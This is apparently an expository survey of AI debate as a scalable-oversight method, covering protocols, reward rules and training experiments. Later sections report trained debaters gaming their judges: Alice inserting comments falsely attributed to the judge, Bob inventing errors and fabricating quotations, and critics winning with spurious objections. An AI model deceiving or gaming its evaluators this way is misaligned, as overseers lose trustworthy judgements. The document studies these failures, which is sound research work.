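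Demski also worried about the end of the debate. A debater who knows nobody can reply to the last statement can say anything in it. One turn earlier, the same debater can say anything that takes more than one turn to refute, and so on back to the beginning. He suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn. Christiano replied that a judge at depth 0 should accept only what is self-evident. Alice's last-minute 51 would then gain her little, and the judge, doubting it, would also doubt the total.

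This makes a short debate less misleading, but the verdict can still be wrong. With three challenges on a list of 1,024 numbers, the debaters would still be disputing the sum of 128 numbers when time ran out, and a judge who had to name a winner could only guess.

Kosoy doubted factored cognition, the underlying assumption that a judge can rely on an argument too large to take in as a whole by checking small parts of it. She thought debate could be useful without it, because an AI system might find an answer much faster than all of humanity could, and people might still be able to follow the full explanation. In the example, the judge would have time to add up the entire list while the debaters pointed out slips, and the judge's honest belief would be a good enough verdict. Demski liked this version much better, but it gives up the questions whose full argument no person could read. Christiano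 said he mostly cared about the more ambitious aim.

### OpenAI's debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested such rules on human debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates with assigned answers, in which one expert honestly defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a clearly worse one. One puzzle was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The non-expert judges had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

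Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but the early debates fell well short of that target. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team accepted that honesty would be optimal if it beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time, but they wanted it to have a clear, systematic advantage, and one they could see without large statistical comparisons.

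In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often avoided committing to anything. When an opponent asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, one debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Dishonest debaters also broke the problem into claims that were each true but together led to the wrong conclusion.

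The team responded with a stricter format.

1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, each with two to four claims that fit into 250 characters.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections it has received.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater pick which one.
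5. When the debate reaches its depth limit, or no challenges remain, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

The judge also assumes that one debater is perfectly honest, so anything both debaters accept counts as true, and a debater caught lying loses. This is why a single check on the list of numbers is enough. Alice and Bob agree about the first six numbers, so once the judge finds that 12 and 8 make 20, the total has to be 91. In an assigned debate, the designer can make the assumption true by instructing one side to be honest. When debaters choose their answers, they may both be lying. The team argued that this doesn't matter for optimal play, which depends only on how well an honest debater does against each kind of dishonest one. It may matter for training, because if the judge favours only complete honesty, a debater who becomes somewhat less dishonest may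 get no reward for it.

Forcing debaters to make short, definite claims revealed a new problem, ambiguity. Suppose Alice claims that a list adds up to 98, with 50 "up to the fourth number" and 48 "from the fourth number". If Bob disputes the 48, Alice says that it includes the fourth number, 7, and is correct. If he instead objects that she counted the 7 twice, she says that she meant the numbers after the fourth. Either defence works in a round about that point alone, and Bob has little space to show that they conflict. The team's example uses the word "between" in the same way to count a prime number twice. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity of "the displacement of the iceberg", which could include or exclude the trapped air.

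Their remedy was cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim, before she knew which part he would attack. He asks whether the second stretch includes the fourth number. If the copy says yes, he attacks the addition, and if it says no, he attacks the 48. He can ask several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers.

The designer can produce such a copy of a language model by removing the later messages from its input. For human debaters, one substitute was to return to the earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. Another, which the team hadn't tested, was to have a teammate answer after seeing only the earlier rounds.

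Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but Barnes and colleagues suspected that it leaves the game with no equilibrium. A debater does best when its copies agree with one another but its opponent, a copy of the same network, can't predict their answers. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners must show the same hand and can't confer in secret. An honest debater probably suffers less from this problem, since its copies can agree by telling the truth, but that doesn't show that training would settle on honesty.

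### Flaws that neither debater can find

In all these examples, Bob knew which subtotal was wrong. Suppose instead that the list has 1,024,000 numbers, and both debaters can add a thousand numbers exactly but can only estimate the sums of longer stretches. They happen to know the true total but can't prove it to the judge. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She estimates the sum of each half, adjusts both estimates until they add up to her total, and does the same for whichever half Bob disputes.

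Bob knows there is an error but not where it is, so he must choose halves at random. If Alice's subtotals are wrong for 8 of the 1,024 blocks of a thousand, his ten choices lead him to a wrong block less than 1% of the time. Otherwise he reaches a correct block, finds no error and loses. Alice doesn't need to know where the errors are.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and colleagues give a counting version of the example, but they also ran into the problem in a real debate. Barnes was arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure the distances had to be equal, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't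 say where. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but the format was meant to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other.

If the designer let Bob win just because he said that there must be a mistake somewhere, Bob could also win against a correct total. In both cases, the judge would see a long argument, a few parts that check out and an opponent who insists that some other part is wrong.

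### What unlimited debaters can prove

Complexity theory describes conditions under which the false side has to lose. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. If Alice may make one statement, she can give the judge a solution that it could check but not find. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only with a statement that survives every possible reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Such debates can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying every continuation, one at a time, in about as much memory as one transcript needs.

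Counting primes works much like adding the list. Alice states how many primes are below some limit and how many fall in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Numbers of up to 100 bits give about 10³⁰ candidates, but about a hundred challenges lead to a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test that number. Cross-examination extends the result to a larger class, NEXP, which includes questions whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs. It helps when intermediate results are too long to write down. If each subtotal had more digits than the judge could read, for example, Bob could ask a copy of Alice for one digit at a time.

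The PSPACE theorem assumes that each debater is assigned a side, so one of them must defend the wrong answer. An honest equilibrium here means only that the debater with the right answer wins under optimal play. The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the one with the right answer can find any flaw in the other's argument, and obfuscated arguments can't arise.

### Doubly-efficient debate

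*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a form of debate in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the task is.

In one version, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to a mistake. On the list of eight, she would give the running totals 14, 23, 43, 50, 56, 71, 83 and 91. If one were wrong, Bob would name it and the judge would check it with a single addition. On a list of a million numbers, Alice has to write a million running totals, but the judge still checks only one. Obfuscation doesn't work because Bob can go through every step. This version requires a complete argument, in steps that people could have checked if they had the time, so it saves the judge's time but not the debaters'.

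People don't always agree, so in another version Alice states how likely a person is to agree with each step. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a ¾ chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾.

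The number of ratings needed depends on how much the final answer can change when the raters' probabilities shift slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this sensitivity *K*, and the number of ratings grows with *K*². Even when *K* is 1, the formula in their protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the work grows with the length of the task, but it doesn't give a practical number of ratings.

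Alice always claims the answer is yes, and Bob always disputes it. The side that is right has a fixed strategy that works against any opponent, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. When people's judgements vary, this strategy wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. In use, the debate still runs, but without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

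### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to splitting claims into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob states how likely a yes is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice gains if his new probabilities show that she predicted the direction of his error correctly, and loses if they show the opposite.
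4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Suppose Alice splits a false total into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being wrong. Alice will probably pick a correct part, where his estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she obfuscates again in the next round, it will be off by at most 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns very little. The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average, using somewhat more computation than she does. The extra computation grows steeply with the number of subclaims, reaching a factor of about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

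If Alice is honest, the danger is that Bob unfairly doubts everything she says. She can pursue his worst estimate through successive rounds until he contradicts himself or human judgement contradicts him. The rewards grow each round, so this late win outweighs her earlier losses.

For this to work, her argument has to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. Then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

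An exact sum is about as unstable as an argument can be, because one wrong subtotal makes the total wrong. If Alice splits the list into *q* parts, ρ equals *q*. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) after *d* levels of splitting, or 1/2,048 for ten levels of halving. The designer might have to run thousands of debates to notice the difference, so the protocol saves little compared with having Bob pick halves at random. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests leaving exact mathematical claims to software that checks formal proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

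Alice loses if she has no stable argument, even when she is right. The protocol then fails to reward a true answer, but it still doesn't reward false ones.

This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then picks his best response. If the conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly in every such equilibrium. The designer can also tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked, unlike in Kovařík and Carey's symmetric game.

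### Proofs without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether a designer can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. They instead use a single model that must prove to the judge that it carried out a task correctly, including the steps that rely on human judgement.

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that rules this out for some tasks. If every human judgement matters to the outcome, the judge has to check them all. They therefore consider tasks whose result stays the same when a small share of the judgements is wrong, which lets the judge rely on random checks. If the result holds when up to 5% of the judgements are wrong, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error if more than 5% are wrong. The full protocol also has to establish that the model asked people the right questions. Chen and colleagues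 have a second method for cases where the source of the answers has a simple algebraic structure.

| Result | Who picks the claim | Who has to oppose it | What honesty means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues | The designer asks a yes/no question, and Alice has to argue for yes | Bob has to argue for no | The right side wins under optimal play |
| Doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Alice has to claim yes, but may supply her own solution | Bob has to dispute it | The right side has an affordable strategy that works against any opponent |
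| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Alice chooses yes or no, and then the subclaims | Nobody argues for the other answer, but Bob loses what Alice gains | Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every equilibrium |
| Single-model proofs of Chen and colleagues | The model | Nobody | The judge rejects a false claim with high probability |

None of these results describes an equilibrium in which both debaters choose the true answer, but the ones with fixed sides can still predict one because they supply entries for *M*. In doubly-efficient debate, the right side wins at least 60% of the time when people's judgements vary, so defending the truth against the falsehood earns at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This advantage would make truth-telling the only equilibrium if the designer let both debaters choose between yes and no before playing.

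## The judge's probability as the reward

That figure of 0.2 comes from scoring every win as 1 and every loss as −1, however sure the judge was. A designer can instead ask the judge how likely each answer is to be correct and base the rewards on those probabilities.

For an assigned yes/no question, let *p* be the judge's final probability for yes. The debater defending yes earns 2*p* − 1, and the debater defending no earns 1 − 2*p*. If *p* is 0.75, the debaters earn 0.5 and −0.5. If *p* is 1, they earn 1 and −1, as with an ordinary verdict for yes.

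*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk about joint research at New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic, described training debaters on the judge's confidence in this way. The judge may also stay at 50–50 when one side has argued much better but hasn't made a complete case, and both debaters then get a reward of 0. This means the judge doesn't have to pick a winner when an argument is obfuscated. But a debater with a false answer still gains by confusing the judge, since a debater who clearly loses gets −1.

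A stated probability is also less noisy than a verdict. Suppose a judge who is 75% sure of yes rules for yes three times out of four. The debater defending yes receives 0.5 on average whether the reward is based on the probability or the verdict, but each verdict gives either 1 or −1. The designer would need about 75 verdicts on the same debate to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1.

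### What the finer signal changes

If the judge always rules for the more likely side, the two rewards encourage different behaviour. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.45 to a debater's answer, and the debater has one turn left. The debater could make a wild accusation against its opponent, which would have a 40% chance of raising that probability to 0.60 and would otherwise lower it to 0.10.

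Under the win-or-lose reward, the debater earns −1 if it leaves the accusation out. If it makes the accusation, it wins 40% of the time and earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so it does better to make it. Under the linear reward, leaving the accusation out earns 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.1. Making it earns 0.2 when it succeeds and −0.8 when it fails, which averages 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.4, so the debater does better to leave it out.

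The linear reward also rises when a debater makes progress with the judge but still loses. If a debater raises the judge's probability for its answer from 0.10 to 0.40, it loses either way, but its linear reward rises from −0.8 to −0.2. Early in training, when a debater with the true answer often loses, this difference can teach it which arguments help.

The new reward can change which answers debaters choose. Suppose two debaters choose freely between yes and no, and that when they disagree, the judge's final probability for the true answer is 0.55 in 60% of debates and 0.10 in the rest. Under the win-or-lose reward, defending the truth earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so both debaters choose it. Under the linear reward, it earns 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.26, so both choose the false answer. If the judge's final probability is instead 0.45 in 60% of debates and 0.90 in the rest, only the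 linear reward makes both debaters tell the truth. The designer therefore has to recheck the condition on the table *M* for the reward used in training.

### Kosoy's rule for free answers

In her discussion with Demski, Kosoy proposed a version for debaters who write their own answers. The judge states a probability *p*1 that the first debater's answer is correct and a probability *p*2 that the second's is. The first debater earns *p*1 − *p*2 and the second earns *p*2 − *p*1.

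The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because both answers can be right or both wrong. For example, 23 and 29 are both right if the question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30.

| Answers | *p*1 | *p*2 | First debater earns | Second debater earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 27 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 23 and 23 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 and 29 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 and 27 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

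On a yes/no question where the debaters disagree, *p*2 equals 1 − *p*1, so the first debater's reward is 2*p*1 − 1, the same as when the answers are assigned.

This reward needs no separate rule for ties, and nobody has to decide whether two answers are the same. If the judge gives "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and "the FBI" the same probability, both debaters get zero reward. If the judge slightly prefers one wording and assigns 0.82 and 0.78, the difference in reward is only 0.04, whereas a forced verdict would give one debater a full win for style. But debaters who share an answer still get no training signal.

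A user also learns more from two probabilities than from a verdict. If the judge ends with a probability of 0.3 for the first debater's answer and 0.1 for the second's, the first debater wins 0.2, mostly by discrediting its opponent, but the user can see that the winning answer is probably wrong.

The rule's main weakness is that it favours vague answers. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened. One debater says 1932, and the judge is 80% sure this is right. The other says "some time in the twentieth century", and the judge is 99% sure. The vague answer earns 0.19, and better judging can't prevent this, because a statement can never be more likely than a vaguer one that follows from it. The judge in the 2018 game avoids the problem by looking for the most useful true statement. A designer using Kosoy's rule could instead ask the judge for the probability that an answer is both correct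 and as specific as the question requires.

Debaters can face a cycle like the one between *t*, *x* and *y* only if the answers' probabilities change enough with their rivals. A lone writer never faces a cycle because there is no rival answer. In a debate, each debater attacks the other's answer, and a debater defending *y* may have a better attack on *t* than one defending *x*. The probability of *t* then depends on which answer it is paired with, so a cycle is possible.

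### Linear, logarithmic and log-odds rewards

The designer could also set the reward to the logarithm of the judge's probability or of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, the debaters defending yes and no earn the following.

| Judge's probability for yes | Linear: 2*p* − 1 and 1 − 2*p* | Logarithmic: log *p* and log(1 − *p*) | Log-odds: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and its negative |
|---|---|---|---|
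| 0.50 | 0 and 0 | −0.69 and −0.69 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 and −0.80 | −0.11 and −2.30 | 2.20 and −2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 and −0.98 | −0.01 and −4.61 | 4.60 and −4.60 |

The linear and log-odds rewards are zero-sum, but the logarithmic reward is not. Under the logarithmic reward, the two debaters' rewards sum to −1.39 when the judge is undecided and −4.62 when the judge is 99% sure, so both debaters benefit from keeping the judge uncertain. Subtracting the opponent's logarithmic reward from each debater's own removes this common interest and gives the log-odds reward.

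A log-odds reward gives the same credit for a piece of evidence whatever the judge's starting probability. Evidence that multiplies the judge's odds by 4 always adds 1.39 to the reward. Under the linear reward, the same evidence adds 0.6 if it moves the judge from 0.50 to 0.80, but only about 0.07 if the judge was already at 0.95. But log-odds have no upper limit, so near-certainty earns a very large reward. Suppose the judge is at 0.90, and one more argument would move the judge to either 0.99 or 0.75 with equal chance. Making the argument lowers the average linear reward from 0.80 to 0.74 but raises the average log-odds reward from 2.20 to 2.85.

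Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared these rewards in one round of training each. The model trained on log-odds beat one trained only on which speech the judge preferred in 71% of debates, and the model trained on the logarithm did so in 67%. Both lost narrowly to the model trained directly on the judge's confidence, winning 42% and 41% of debates against it. This comparison shows which reward produced the more persuasive debater, not which one led the judge to the truth. (The paper also treats confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 as equally far apart in log-odds as 0.99 and 0.9. The gaps are actually 4.4 and 2.4.)

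### Paying the judge for accuracy

All of these rewards go to the debaters, and none gives the judge a reason to be accurate. To give the judge one, the designer needs a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when forecasters report what they believe.

One such rule gives the judge a penalty equal to the square of the error. Suppose the judge believes that yes has a 70% chance of being correct. If the judge reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if yes is correct and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't, which averages 0.21. The average penalty is 0.30 for a report of 1 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. The judge therefore does best to report 0.7.

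The linear formula discourages reckless gambles by debaters, but it would train the judge to exaggerate. If the judge earned 2*p* − 1 when yes was correct and 1 − 2*p* when it wasn't, a judge who believed yes was 70% likely to be correct would earn 0.16 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.40 by reporting 1.

Unlike the debaters' rewards, a scoring rule also requires someone to know the correct answer. The plan in Bowman's talk is to train judges extensively on questions with known answers and then use them on harder ones. He calls it a big open question whether the training will transfer. He also worries about blind spots, meaning kinds of argument that people keep misjudging however often they are corrected.

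A judge who gives honest, well-calibrated probabilities can still be persuaded of a false answer. Suppose a judge has practised on questions with known answers until 80% of the answers rated 0.8 are correct. The debaters then discover a type of fabricated expert testimony that raises the judge's probability for a false answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The judge reports this new belief sincerely, and the debater's linear reward rises from −0.6 to 0.6. The squared-error rule would penalize the judge 0.64 for this mistake on a practice question, but it can't be applied when nobody knows the answer, so the judge receives no penalty to learn from.

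A well-calibrated judge can also have poor judgement. A judge who says 0.5 after every assigned yes/no debate is perfectly calibrated if yes is correct half the time, but learns nothing from the arguments and gives the debaters the same reward whatever they argue. When debaters choose their own answers, good average calibration is even weaker evidence of good judgement, because they look for the false answer that the judge rates highest.

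### Four agents and a secret coin

Kosoy's four-AI scheme combines her rule with a secret coin flip. Agents A1 and A2 write the answers, B1 and B2 argue about them, and the judge assigns probability *p*1 to A1's answer and *p*2 to A2's. The coin makes one of A1 and A2 the proponent and the other the opponent, and only those two know which is which.

| Coin flip | A1 earns | A2 earns | B1 earns | B2 earns |
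|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 is the proponent | *p*1 | −*p*1 | *p*1 − *p*2 | *p*2 − *p*1 |
| A2 is the proponent | −*p*2 | *p*2 | *p*1 − *p*2 | *p*2 − *p*1 |

Each pair plays a zero-sum game, whichever way the coin lands. For example, if the judge's final probabilities are 0.7 and 0.25 and A1 is the proponent, the rewards are 0.7 for A1, −0.7 for A2, 0.45 for B1 and −0.45 for B2.

The opponent's reward doesn't include the probability of its own answer. When A1 is the proponent, A2 earns −*p*1 regardless of the probability the judge gives A2's answer, so that answer helps A2 only if it makes A1's look worse. Suppose A1 says Bali, which is the best destination, and A2 has three options.

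| A2's answer | *p*1 | *p*2 | A2 earns as opponent | A2 would earn under *p*2 − *p*1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Somewhere warm | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.80 | 0.15 |
| Alaska | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.30 |

A2 does best with Alaska, because B2 can use it to cast doubt on Bali. The vague answer no longer helps the opponent, because it is compatible with Bali and so leaves *p*1 unchanged. It would still help a proponent, whose reward is the judge's probability for its own answer.

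The opponent usually gains by offering a plausible false alternative when the proponent tells the truth, but its best alternative may be the truth when the proponent lies. So the scheme generally has no truth-telling equilibrium, although it can give the proponent a reason to tell the truth. Every answering agent also spends half its training as the opponent, learning to invent distracting answers, so a user would have to tell the agent that it is the proponent before asking it a question.

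In Kosoy's scheme, B1 and B2 can see each other's internal workings but not those of A1 and A2, so they can't prove to the judge which answer came from the proponent. The answers themselves may still reveal this, as they may when the speaking order is hidden.

### Hubinger's market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposed a different use of the judge's probability. Its protocol uses two models, a market and an adversary, with a human judge. Elasky and colleagues list it among the protocols that extend oversight research beyond basic debate.

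1. The market sees a claim and predicts what probability the judge will give it at the end.
2. The adversary adds the argument that it expects to move this prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. The market revises its prediction, and the two repeat this for several rounds.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a probability. Training moves the market's predictions towards that number and rewards the adversary for the shifts it caused.

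Suppose the market's initial prediction for a claim is 0.70. The adversary presents a counterargument, and the prediction falls to 0.40. The adversary can then earn more by exposing a flaw in its own counterargument, which raises the prediction to 0.60. If the judge also ends at 0.60, training moves the market's initial prediction closer to 0.60 next time. When training has worked, the adversary can't say anything that changes the prediction, and the user can use the market's initial prediction without hearing any arguments.

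The designer can train the market with a proper scoring rule even if nobody knows the correct answer, because the rule compares the market's prediction with the judge's final belief. But this also means the market is trained to reproduce the judge's mistakes. If a misleading argument raises the judge's probability for a false claim to 0.9 and no reply lowers it, a perfectly trained market predicts 0.9.

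In market making, the market predicts what the judge would believe after hearing the adversary's best arguments. This doesn't fit either debate format. The adversary has no assigned side and argues in whichever direction the market is furthest off. Only the market gives an answer, so there is no equilibrium in which two debaters both choose the truth.

### The runs of 2023 and 2024

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports the first training runs from the joint agenda of NYU and Anthropic. The debaters and the judge were versions of the Claude 2 model. Each debater defended one of two assigned answers to a question about a long story. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments, in which software had marked the genuine quotes. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's.

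The reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, which is the log-odds reward. The judge trained at the same time, using supervised learning on the correct answers. The usual form of supervised learning is equivalent to a logarithmic scoring rule. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 steps. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing the arguments stayed at 67%, so the arguments clearly helped. Each version of the main judge faced the same range of debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make any of the judges more accurate.

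Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of reading question, again with assigned answers, but kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. The researchers therefore trained it on human judges' verdicts and confidence levels, and read its confidence from the probability it gave to each debater's name. This improved its calibration, but perhaps 10% of the human verdicts were wrong, so the judge learned to imitate people's beliefs, including their mistakes.

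In training, a small Llama 3 model wrote two versions of each speech, and the judge's final confidence showed which worked better and by how much. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of the model, compared with 31% for the model before self-play. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant on the judge's confidence did not produce this improvement.

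The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well when another model judged (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). This is fairly good evidence that an opponent discourages tricks that work on only one judge. But the opponent's replies weren't the reason, since one-turn debates, in which no one could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts.

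Before self-play, Arnesen and colleagues also asked the model which side it would rather defend, and it picked the correct one 66% of the time. On the questions where it picked the wrong side, the judge of a debate with assigned sides reached the right answer 65.7% of the time. Assigning sides therefore recovered many of the correct answers that the model's own preference would have missed, though the model had not been trained to prefer correct answers.

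### The runs of 2026

The strongest evidence so far comes from the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which Bob criticised Alice's maths solutions. A single network of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself.

The reward was the share of eight judge votes, which can differ from the judge's stated probability. If the judge is 60% sure each time that Alice should win and always votes for the likelier verdict, Alice gets all eight votes and earns 1 instead of 0.6. The share gives more information than a single vote only when the votes are not all the same.

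Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. After 30% of training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge remained accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came directly from the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the 2-point gain, because a designer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% chance that debate has a higher peak than training without Bob, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the estimate treats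 repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

In their most relevant test of the choice of answers, they told Alice to give wrong ones. She did at first, but training on the judge's votes overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. Solving the problem correctly was apparently the easiest way for a debater to win when she could choose her answer. The result was the same with and without Bob, so the freedom to choose may explain it better than the debate does.

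Bob had no such freedom. When Kenton and colleagues told him to mislead a judge that couldn't reason at length, he invented errors throughout training. Under his normal instructions, Bob also learned to bluff against this weaker judge, for example by making up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply helped the judge, but she too started writing in capitals and making accusations.

Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest Bob in principle, because the finished system gives only Alice's first answer. But they expect strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, to find and exploit the judge's errors unless something else prevents it. The word limits on Bob's criticisms helped prevent it here.

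Two further experiments support this expectation. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest this is because the judge makes similar errors on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. They also trained Bob with the correct answers, rewarding him for leading the judge to the right verdict. Another version of Bob learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well, but this one improved only slowly, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to convince this judge of it.

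Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar run by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Both can happen at once, because a solver can still improve when the judge rejects too many correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these runs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and call the exploitation of judges an open challenge.

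In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only estimates probabilities. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that needed less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. For every pair, the judge gave a probability that the solution was correct, which the researchers read from its internal scores for a one-word verdict. They could then calculate what would happen if the model drew ten solutions at random and kept the one the judge rated most likely to be correct. Under this rule, the top-rated solution of the 50 has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a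 random draw. Votes would have been too coarse, because many solutions would have tied with five votes out of five.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's probability alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reversed that drop. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues, where critics that didn't train alongside Alice brought no benefit. The comparison used only 28 problems across three fields, too few to detect a small effect. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may start to matter only once the solver has learned to exploit an untrained one. A long training run gives the solver thousands of chances to learn this, far more than choosing the best of ten solutions does.

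## What experiments with assigned and chosen answers found

Most debate experiments run each debate once, with a search algorithm, people or existing language models as the debaters, and count how often the true answer wins. This measures how much of an advantage the truth has against a particular opponent and judge. Because these experiments don't train the debaters on the judge's verdict, they can't show which answers debaters would learn to choose.

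### Committing to a lie in the digit test

In Irving and colleagues' digit test, one player is honest and the other lies. They had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, and they kept it fixed during the games because training it alongside the players would have required the correct answers, which nobody has in a real debate.

| | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's wins, liar names no digit | Honest player's wins, liar names its digit first |
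|---|---|---|---|
| **6 pixels** | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| **4 pixels** | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

If the liar names a digit at the start, the judge compares only that digit with the true one. Otherwise, the judge picks whichever of the ten digits looks most likely, and the liar wins if the pick is wrong. This is the same as letting the liar name its digit after the last pixel, because it would then name the wrong digit that looked most likely. The two versions therefore differ only in when the liar has to choose. Choosing late raised the liar's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four.

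Suppose the digit is a 4. If the liar has committed to 9, the honest player can use all its pixels to show where a 4 and a 9 differ. A liar who hasn't committed to a digit can give up on the 9 once those pixels appear and reveal pixels that would also fit a 7. The honest player then has to rule out every wrong digit with the two or three pixels it controls.

Commitment also made the order of play much less important. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. Kovařík and Carey proposed that designers who don't know the right answers could treat a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign. In the digit test, where the answers are known, the judge made more mistakes in the version with the larger order effect.

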